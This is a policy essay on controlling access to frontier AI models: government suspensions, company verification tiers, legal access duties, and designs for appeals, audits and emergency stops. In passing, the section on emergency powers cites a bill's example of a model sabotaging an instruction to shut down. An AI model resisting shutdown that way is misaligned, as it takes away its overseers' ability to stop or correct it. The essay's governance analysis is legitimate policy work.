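Suppose officials thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the jailbreak would cause $10 billion of damage over the next two weeks, and that withdrawing the model would cost its users and developer $20 million a day. Leaving it online would cause an expected loss of $500 million, while a two-week suspension would cost $280 million, so officials would be right to suspend the model before they were sure.

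Suppose that three days of testing cut the estimated chance to 1 per cent. If the danger is spread evenly over the two weeks, the expected damage in the remaining 11 days is about $79 million, but continuing the suspension would cost $220 million, so officials should lift it. When officials act on thin evidence because the danger is urgent, they also have reason to review the decision within days, but Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

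Speed does not explain the letter's scope either. A jailbreak works for an American attacker as well as a foreign one, so nationality was a poor measure of the danger. The vetted organisations using Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way round Fable's safeguards gave them little new. Officials may have had a separate worry about foreign staff at those organisations, but the letter did not mention one. If officials had been required to write even a paragraph of reasons, they might have noticed this difference between Mythos 5 and Fable. They recognised it two weeks later, when they restored Mythos 5 first.

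For GPT-5.6, officials had more time. The model was unreleased, OpenAI had already shown them what it could do, and nobody had reported an urgent flaw. The better defence is that officials did not yet know what to put in a rule. That defence was reasonable in June, when the benchmark was unfinished, but much less so after August. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course, in which the Commerce Department would identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the export control list.

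### What has to stay secret

Some secrecy is also justified, especially for test questions. The order makes the benchmark classified but does not require the framework to be classified, though parts of the framework may reveal details of the benchmark.

The administration could black out those parts and still publish how to apply, which agency decides, how long it may take, what makes an organisation a trusted partner, and whether a refused developer gets reasons. None of this would help someone attack a computer network. Large AI companies have already read the framework, so the government does not regard it as too sensitive to share outside government. Keeping it from everyone else mainly disadvantages smaller developers and the public that the reviews are supposed to protect.

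## AI companies as gatekeepers of their own models

Officials may have some influence over releases, but AI companies run most of the gates on use. They decide which security firms and laboratories may use their strongest models with fewer safeguards, and they write the criteria, check the applications and handle the complaints.

### Why the company keeps the model on its own computers

The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described the idea behind these gates in *Structured Access* (2022). Debate had mostly been about whether developers should publish their models or keep them secret. Shevlane recommended that developers keep a dangerous model on their own computers and let others use it remotely. Users get the model's answers but cannot copy it or retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

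Every request then goes through the company. The user signs in, so the company knows which account sent it. Software screens the request, the model answers it, and the company can store the exchange in case it needs to investigate. The company can therefore answer a hospital's security team and refuse an anonymous user who asks the same question. It can also tighten a safeguard overnight or close an account.

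Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default storage period of 30 days for Mythos models. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to biology models, explains that a company needs monitoring to detect users who gradually drift into misuse after an initial identity check, and needs the identity check to establish who was responsible.

Even together, these controls can fail, because an approved employee can turn dishonest or a thief can steal a login. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

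### Anthropic's move from invitations to published criteria

Anthropic's first programme for Mythos was invitation-only, with no published criteria that an outsider could try to meet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members received access to Mythos Preview and a share of up to $100 million in usage credits.

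Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within about two months. This result strongly supports the decision to give defenders early access, and also shows how much an organisation could lose by being left out.

The White House reportedly opposed a plan to widen access from about 50 organisations to about 120. But on 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more, after what it described as several weeks of close work with the US government and others. Nobody has publicly explained what changed officials' minds, or whether they had the power to stop the expansion. A rejected organisation could not have known whether to complain to Anthropic or to the government.

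On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the invitation list with three tiers open to any eligible applicant. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies the gate by explaining that the company's ordinary models block most security work, because the skills that help a defender fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms in detail. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for people who attack computer systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs:

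- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The imaginary twelve-person company that failed a two-year trading rule because it had traded for only eighteen months would pass this one. It would also have to attest to background checks and several security controls. Because it works for hospitals and not only on its own systems, it would then need separate approval for client work, and that approval takes about a week.

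Even a firm that meets every criterion has no right to admission, because "matching a row doesn't guarantee approval." The criteria therefore constrain applicants more than they constrain Anthropic, just as the chip export rules constrain exporters more than they constrain the Commerce Department.

Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest tier in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. It sets no target for the top tier because it reviews each of those applications in depth with the US government. It promises applicants an email with a decision or a request for more information, but it does not promise reasons or mention an appeal. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. This works well for a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but less well if the reviewer misread the certificate, because the firm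 may not know what went wrong.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". These are all standards, and the last could favour a large firm over an equally honest small one. When an organisation applies, an outside company may first verify the business. OpenAI then carries out "internal eligibility and suitability checks", according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

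| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, nature of the work, account security | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus background checks and evidence of skill | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
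| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The same controls, plus authority to test critical systems and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Defensive work with fewer refusals from some models |
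| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised break-in tests, using models specialised for hacking |

Anthropic and OpenAI give individuals different access to their newest models. Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos, so an independent researcher can use the company's strongest security model for defensive work. At OpenAI, an individual approved for Blue gets fewer refusals from some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards.

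OpenAI is unusually frank about how little a refused individual can do. It states that if an account remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision or give details about the checks behind it. In a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant reported passing the identity check and still being turned away. Support staff had apparently replied that they could neither find the cause nor refer the case to anyone else. Such an outcome is to be expected under the policy, though one complaint cannot show how common it is.

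Approved users have little protection either. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed the affected individuals from Blue and apologised. They had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. A government agency that withdrew a licence because of its own mistake would usually owe the holder notice and a hearing.

OpenAI's contract with organisations lets it take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund. A safety clause would let the company cut off a customer it suspected of planning an attack, but the words "or its business" could also cover a customer who was merely inconvenient. Anthropic also claims sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access, but ties that discretion to activity that violates its policies.

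### Access for biologists

Approval for security work does not loosen a model's safeguards on biology. Researchers who want those loosened have to apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.2. In late August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was still working with the US government to set up Mythos access for life scientists and had just enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists could use its Opus models, but the more capable Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development.

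Participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program get access for a year, or about six months for high-risk work, after which Anthropic can review them again. An expiry date is a useful compromise between trusting someone indefinitely and monitoring everything they do.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI says it considers signs of good governance and safety, including an institution's biosafety and security controls. A small laboratory with excellent biosafety but no service agreement is therefore ineligible.

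AI companies have good reason to be stricter about biology than about hacking. A security team can use a model to fix the same flaws an attacker would exploit, often within days. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute, so early access to a model gives defenders less of an advantage.

### What academic access programmes publish

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer AI models or computing power to academic researchers. AI companies ran six, including the Life Sciences Verification Program. Universities, a consortium and a public agency ran the rest. Nine of the ten stated who was eligible. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used the access or achieved anything with it.

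The number of awards is a poor substitute for those measures. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, had received a workspace for 25 people at a US university. The university required staff to check with its technology department before acquiring AI tools, even free ones. Eighteen days after the request, Lavinda had only an automated receipt. The AI company could count the workspace as awarded even though the research team did not have permission to use it.

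The sample is small and mostly American. Even if Lavinda had picked the ten programmes at random, six out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 31 and 83 per cent. Most of the programmes provide credits, accounts or computing time rather than models with fewer safeguards, so the results are only a rough guide to gates such as Glasswing.

Lavinda classified the documents in two AI-assisted passes, each done without access to the other's results. The passes agreed on how long access lasted for all ten programmes, but on whether an award led directly to usable access for only five. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both passes can misread a document in the same way. The figures for eligibility and duration are the safest, because anyone can check them against the published terms.

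### One company as maker, regulator and appeals court

A company with a restricted access programme builds the model, decides how dangerous it is, writes the admission criteria and applies them. If an applicant objects, the same company judges the objection. None of these programmes provides the outside forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

The company also has money at stake. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. A rival security vendor that wants to build a product on Anthropic's restricted models has to tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. There may be good safety reasons for that. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has misused an applicant's plans, but a vendor that suspected it had would have nobody independent to ask.

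Defenders of company control point out that the developer knows its model best, because it has run the tests and sees the attempts at misuse. They add that an outside agency would often approve whatever the developer proposed. These are good reasons to let the company judge what its model can do, but weaker reasons to let it judge the applicants, since Anthropic has no special insight into whether a testing firm in Leeds is honest. Anthropic partly recognises this by accepting outside accreditations as evidence.

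Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is much shorter than the 90 days US agencies have to decide on a chip export application, and a company can suspend a suspicious account at once. It could still let someone else review the suspension a few days later.

Companies' most natural reply is that nobody has a general right to buy their products. A chemical supplier may turn away a customer it distrusts without holding a hearing. An AI company that had to justify every refusal might accept applicants it has doubts about to avoid the argument. Constitutional duties of fair procedure bind governments, not private sellers. This reply is persuasive if the customer can go elsewhere, but less so if only two or three companies sell anything comparable, or if officials help choose the customers, as they reportedly did with GPT-5.6.

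Unlike a licensing official, a company loses revenue when it turns away a good customer, so it has a reason to avoid mistaken refusals. But that revenue may be tiny compared with what the customer's access is worth to everyone else. Suppose a careful review costs $2,000 and a small firm would bring the company $1,000 in profit. Refusing the firm without a review leaves the company $1,000 better off than reviewing and accepting it, even if the firm's work would have spared hospitals $500,000 in damage.

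### Smaller defenders, foreign users and rivals

Large organisations had a head start under Glasswing, and the new tiers preserve part of it. Anthropic said that existing members would move to Specialized Access, its top tier. New applicants for that tier must prove that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Treating existing members more generously than later applicants is consistent with Stigler's account of regulation.

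Smaller defenders have also benefited. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). An individual can now get Defense Access with a photo identity document and a paid account. But individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers at either company, so a freelance tester who writes attack code for consenting clients would have to join or form an organisation.

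Foreign users' access depends on both a company's judgement and the US government's. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than fifteen countries and reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order cut off foreign nationals. The third-party guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* (mythos.one) reports that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organisations in September.

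The criteria Anthropic published in October do not require applicants to be American, but US officials help review the top tier. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A German power company's defences may therefore depend on a decision made abroad, under criteria that its own government did not help write and cannot review.

Like other private gatekeepers, AI companies may gain by excluding their rivals. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking terms that forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing and comparisons. That exception matters because a company that could stop rivals from testing its model would avoid scrutiny from some of its best-informed critics.

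### What open-weight models do to a gate

An attacker whom Anthropic refuses can wait for another developer to publish the weights of an equally capable model. The attacker can then run that model privately, retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and send as many requests as the hardware allows. Anthropic predicted when it announced Glasswing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

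A gate on a closed model therefore mostly delays attackers. Suppose open-weight developers catch up with a restricted model after nine months, and a defender with access to it can repair 100 flaws a month. A defender admitted on the first day repairs 900 flaws before attackers have an equally good model, while one admitted after six months repairs 300. The faster open-weight developers catch up, the larger the share of this head start that honest applicants lose with each month of vetting, and the less time a refusal delays dishonest ones.

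The gate can still be useful, because nine months can be long enough to repair the software that matters most, and by then the company may have a stronger model that still needs a gate. But the company should loosen its criteria for a model once an equally capable one is freely available, because the old restrictions then mainly affect people who are honest enough to apply.

Open weights also limit the gatekeeper's power. A security firm that Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse can run an open-weight model on its own machines, perhaps with somewhat worse results. If too many honest firms do this, the AI companies lose records that help them spot misuse. An overly strict gate can therefore reduce the amount of security work that anyone supervises.

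### When the law has made private firms serve others

Courts and legislatures have sometimes required private firms to deal with customers or rivals they would rather refuse. The oldest such duty is common carriage. English and American law long required ferries, inns and hauliers open to the public to serve anyone on reasonable terms, and legislatures later applied similar duties to railways and telephone companies. Carriers could still refuse dangerous goods and customers who would not pay.

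The duty applies only to firms that offer to serve the general public. In 1976, the D.C. Circuit held that a firm that decides case by case whom to serve is not a common carrier. This rules out a programme like Daybreak almost by definition, though a chatbot open to everyone would be a closer fit. In 2025, another federal appeals court held that the US communications regulator could not treat even broadband providers as common carriers under existing law. Applying the duty to AI models would probably take a new statute, which would need its own version of the exception for dangerous goods.

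The essential facilities doctrine comes from competition law. In 1912, the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit competing railways on fair terms. Lower courts later developed a four-part test, which a federal appeals court applied in 1983 to AT&T's local telephone network:

- A monopolist controls the facility.
- A competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it.
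- The monopolist denies the competitor access.
- It would be feasible to provide access.

A security vendor that competes with Claude Security could try to meet this test, but a hospital could not, because the doctrine protects competitors, not ordinary customers. The vendor would struggle to show that Anthropic had a monopoly while OpenAI sells similar models, and every good open-weight model makes that harder to show. American courts have also become wary of the doctrine. In 2004, the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognised the doctrine and warned that forced sharing makes judges act as "central planners" who must set prices and terms.

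European courts have traditionally required a competitor to show that access was indispensable, but in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement for platforms designed for other firms to build on. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that such a refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without access, but that a firm may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. An AI company that sells access to outside developers runs a similar platform. It could rely on the same security exception, and a court would then have to decide whether the danger was real.

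The EU Digital Markets Act goes further by setting access duties in advance. A designated gatekeeper that runs an app store, search engine or social network must give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access. It must also publish its general conditions of access, including a way to settle disputes outside court. Applicants to Daybreak lack similar protections.

The EU's Digital Markets Act covers ten listed kinds of service. AI models are not one of them, though a chatbot might count as a search engine or virtual assistant. The usual threshold for designation as a gatekeeper includes 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation, but a model restricted to a few thousand vetted users is far below that threshold.

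## How to build a gate that can answer for its decisions

The Digital Markets Act's duties to publish access conditions and offer a way to settle disputes would improve most AI access programmes, but an official could meet both and still leave an application undecided for a year. An accountable gate needs a safeguard at each point where an application can go wrong, including those where nobody complains.

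### From published criteria to a complete application

Published criteria guide both applicants and reviewers, but they require research beforehand, and applicants will design for the test to some extent. The criteria fail if nobody defines their terms. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

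Someone also has to be able to change the criteria. A House bill from July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let a new under secretary of commerce raise that threshold. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations, so developers could rely on the old threshold until then. But the under secretary could never lower it, even if better training methods made smaller models just as dangerous. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill under which a new definition would have needed a joint resolution of Congress. That requirement would stop officials from changing the threshold to suit themselves, but it could leave a bad one in force for years.

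A deadline for judging an application means little if officials decide when the application is complete and the deadline starts to run. A busy agency can ask for one missing document, wait for it, and then ask for another. One remedy is to give officials five working days to list everything missing, after which an application they haven't responded to counts as complete. This makes officials read files earlier than they would like, and some will send every applicant a long list to be safe. Each item on the list should therefore cite the published requirement behind it.

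### What happens when officials miss the deadline

A deadline for officials has little force unless missing it has consequences. The law can treat their silence as approval, which makes wrongful admissions more likely, or as refusal, which makes wrongful exclusions more likely.

Suppose a gatekeeper receives 5,000 applications a year for a restricted model, 5 per cent of them from people who would misuse it, and misses the deadline on 200. If the late applications resemble the rest, 10 come from people who would misuse the model and 190 from people who would not. Refusing late applications by default shuts out those 190, and if each wrongful refusal costs $50,000 in lost security work, the total is $9.5 million. Approving them by default avoids that loss but admits the 10 who would misuse the model, so it is the better rule unless they do more than $950,000 of damage each on average.

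Either approval or refusal could be the default for an account that the company can close, but refusal is nearly always safer for downloadable weights. Overdue files are also probably worse than average because officials finish the easy ones first, which weakens the case for automatic approval for any kind of access.

Defaults also change how officials behave. An official may refuse a difficult application just before the deadline if silence means approval. Where silence means refusal, the official can turn an applicant away without giving a reason by ignoring the application. Under another House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a developer that had to shut down a model could ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider, and five days of silence would count as a refusal.

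The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed in June has the opposite default. Commerce Department testers at CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the testers ran out of time. CAISI's capacity would therefore limit how many models were fully evaluated before release. If twelve models arrived in a quarter and the testers could finish eight, four would go out without a complete evaluation, and developers might gain by submitting at the same time.

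It would be better to send a late file to a more senior official, who gets another five days, and to count it as late in the published statistics. If that official also misses the deadline, the application could be approved automatically if access is easy to withdraw, and otherwise refused with an immediate right of appeal.

### A named official and written reasons

Nobody was clearly responsible for the decision to hold back GPT-5.6. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person, not just a job title, behind every consequential decision, so that others can later ask that person why they said yes. The public would learn who decided, but only an outside supervisor would know which people inside the organisation had objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

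Naming officials exposes them to lobbying and blame, and may make them more cautious. Naming them fails if senior people decide and a junior official signs. At a gate with thousands of applicants, the decision letter could name the manager who answers for the decision, while the file records who examined the application and who disagreed.

Written reasons let an applicant fix the problem and let a reviewer test the decision. At two hours per refusal and $100 an hour, a gatekeeper that refuses 500 applications a year would spend $100,000 on written reasons. When reasons fail, it is usually because they have become a formula, such as "The applicant has not shown adequate security," which fits almost any application. A useful refusal states the criterion, the evidence that fell short, and what would change the decision.

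Some reasons for a decision have to stay secret, such as intelligence about an applicant's investor. Officials can put these in an annex that a reviewer with security clearance reads in full, and tell the applicant that the annex exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same principle to decision records: "Classification applies to the content, never to the existence of the record."

The danger is that officials will put their whole argument in the annex. The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to describe and justify anything he removed from a published emergency order. It would also let the under secretary overrule a developer's excessive redactions of a safety report, but it would give nobody the specific job of overruling excessive redactions by the secretary. A reviewer with the power to order material moved from the annex into the published order would fill that gap.

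### Appeals and published statistics

An appeal should go to someone who neither made the decision nor works for the person who did. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer fighting an emergency order a hearing inside the Commerce Department, before an officer the secretary may choose. But the secretary would have to hand over all the information he relied on, and would have the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order. Those two duties partly make up for the reviewer's lack of independence.

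Appeals take time and money, and small firms have less of both. They also achieve little if the reviewer defers to the official or can only send the case back. Where the criteria are clear, the reviewer should be able to replace a wrong decision with the right one within a fixed time.

Appeals rarely expose wrongful approvals, because successful applicants have no reason to complain. Appeals also miss every refused firm that gives up. Published statistics can show patterns that nobody would see in a single file. The most useful are the numbers of approvals, refusals and late decisions, the typical wait, and the number of refusals reversed on review, with separate figures for large applicants, small applicants and newcomers. These statistics cost little to compile if officials keep proper records, though figures for a small group may reveal who applied.

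Reversal rates are easy to misread. Suppose officials refuse 500 applications, 50 applicants appeal, and reviewers reverse 20 of the refusals. That is 40 per cent of the appeals but 4 per cent of all refusals. Neither figure is the share of refusals that were wrong, because nobody reviewed the other 450. An agency can also get a low reversal rate by discouraging appeals.

### Checking decisions at random

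To estimate the real error rate, someone outside the licensing team can draw refusals by lot and decide each one again from the original file, without seeing the first decision. Suppose 10 per cent of refusals are wrong. Each file drawn then has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance that 30 in a row are all sound is 0.9³⁰, about 4 per cent. So the probability of finding at least one mistake is

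1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

Finding a mistake is much easier than measuring how common mistakes are. Three errors in 30 files are consistent with a true rate between about 2 and 27 per cent. No errors in 30 suggests a rate below about 10 per cent. If only 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, 30 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 checks.

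This is a particular problem for approvals, where mistakes may be rarer and do more harm. A gatekeeper can add checks on the approvals that look riskiest, as the Gujarat study suggested, but it should report the results separately because those approvals are not a fair sample. If a release gate decides only five cases a year, there are too few to sample, so an outsider should re-examine all five.

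Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fault one sound refusal in twenty, an audit of 30 refusals will produce one or two false alarms, so a second auditor should review every file the first one faults. If both auditors fault a refusal, the applicant should get a new decision.

None of this is very expensive for a gate that handles many applications. If auditing a file costs $2,000, auditing 30 costs $60,000. Fifty appeals at $3,000 each cost $150,000. With $100,000 for written reasons, the total is $310,000, or $62 for each of the 5,000 applications.

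### Stopping access in an emergency

Officials may not have time for any of this if attackers are already using a model. They need a separate power to stop access immediately and argue the case afterward, with a legal limit on how long each order lasts.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would also state the conditions for lifting it.

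The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to rule on the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue beyond that, the secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

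If this bill had been law in June, a similar order against Anthropic would have had to describe the danger and how to get the order lifted. But Anthropic could not have challenged a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. Its restrictions lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before a judge considered the evidence. The public might not have seen the order either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

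The bill would forbid federal officials to use any other law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who described a smaller danger could still use export controls. The Center for American Progress avoids this gap by asking for disclosure and court review of any restriction, whichever law officials use.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people. The developer could challenge the order directly in the D.C. Circuit, but the order would have no expiry date. A good emergency power would combine the two bills' strengths by having both expiry dates and immediate access to a court.

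Under both bills, the person who issued the order decides whether to keep it, unless a court intervenes. Someone who has publicly called a model dangerous will find it awkward to change his mind. A stricter design would let one senior official stop access for 72 hours on a credible written report. An official from another office would have to approve an extension of up to two weeks, and an independent panel would have to approve anything longer. The panel would want test results, not just a report, and two weeks should usually be enough to produce them if the danger is real.

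The official on duty should also be able to admit a firm for 72 hours in an emergency, such as an attack on a hospital on a Friday night. The firm would be monitored more closely and would have to file an ordinary application afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", so officials should practise using both powers.

### Public agencies and private verifiers

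A statutory agency is the obvious body to run a release gate. It can require cooperation, courts can review its decisions, and no developer pays its staff. However, it may struggle to hire people who understand the models, and elected politicians can underfund it. Legislators who worry about these problems sometimes prefer to license private firms to do the checking.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed a theory of such private gatekeepers in the 1980s. As Langenbucher explains, an auditor or lawyer can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. The auditor gains less from the misconduct than the client does and has more to lose, because approving one set of false accounts puts at risk the reputation it has built with many clients and all the other fees that depend on it.

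Langenbucher describes several ways this can fail. Outsiders may be unable to tell that the gatekeeper failed, or one client may pay so much that keeping that client matters more to the gatekeeper than its reputation. Some firms market themselves as accommodating, and firms are more tempted to do what a client wants when they also sell it consulting services.

AI verifiers would probably face most of these problems. New firms have little reputation to lose, and catastrophes are rare enough that a careless verifier might go unnoticed for years. Verifiers would also have very few clients, because the FRONTIER Act would require independent verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If being strict drives away one client, an auditor with 200 equal clients loses 0.5 per cent of its income, while a verifier with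 five would lose 20 per cent.

Making verifiers pay for the harm they fail to prevent would restore some of the incentive. But Langenbucher argues that strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, does not transfer well from financial markets to AI. She recommends accreditation, independence rules and published testing methods instead. She also wants client companies to set up something like an audit committee that can translate between lawyers and engineers.

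The FRONTIER Act goes much further than rejecting strict liability. It would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The act's main sanction is loss of the licence, which would follow if models a verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to report what they find. But if only three firms held licences, the under secretary might hesitate to revoke one.

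Rosenbacke and colleagues would have all developers pay into a common fund, so that none pays its own checker. They suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that an independent private market for this checking does not yet exist. ARI wants the government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private verifiers. That seems the right order, since an agency that has done the checking itself will be better at spotting a verifier that does it badly.

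### Registration and rules built into chips

Governments can also ask developers for information without requiring them to get permission. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme that Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government the size of each advanced model, what data they trained it on, which tests they ran and what risks they knew of. They would not have to pass a test or wait for approval, and the government would keep the information confidential.

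Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new recruit may legally work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model. Registration would thus give officials information and the power to stop commercial use, without creating a queue of applicants they could exploit.

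A register does not help much against criminals, who won't consult it before running downloaded weights. The power to suspend a registration needs the same limits as any other emergency power, because a registration that officials can suspend at will is close to a licence they issue in advance. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of registration, in which large developers register themselves and the under secretary keeps a public list of them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

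Engineers could build some rules into the hardware. For example, they could design a chip that joins a cluster above a certain size only if it holds a digitally signed licence. Because the chip would apply its rule automatically, users could not get around it with flattery or bribes, but they also could not appeal to it. A badly drafted limit would block hospitals as well as attackers, and whoever held the signing keys would become the gatekeeper. Hardware is therefore best for enforcing crude limits already set by a body that works to deadlines, gives reasons and hears appeals.

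### How the 2026 proposals compare

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Kill Switch Act was introduced the same day. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by the end of that month.

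Three stronger proposals followed. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

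| Proposal | What happens before release | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer publishes a report on the model's risks | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer must be able to shut the model down | Officials, after a shutdown order | The homeland security secretary, after an incident |
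| MONITOR Act | The developer needs a licence | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing the licence |
| SAFE AI Act | The model must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary |
| Amodei's November outline | Risk assessment and outside testing | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government, if training is too risky |
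| ARI's conditions | The model must pass a thorough evaluation | The government first, approved private firms later | The government, under a defined procedure |
| *Who Can Say No?* | The developer records who decided and who objected | A supervisor independent of the developer | The supervisor, for a short published list of actions |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare, partly because government staff would test models themselves. They object that most of it would take 18 months to come into force. They say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formalising the practice could still be an improvement, since a formal refusal gives a developer a decision to contest.

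The three questions in *Who Can Say No?* are a good way to compare the proposals, although Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote them for anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. The first is who inside the organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes. The second is who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer includes a name, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has tested.

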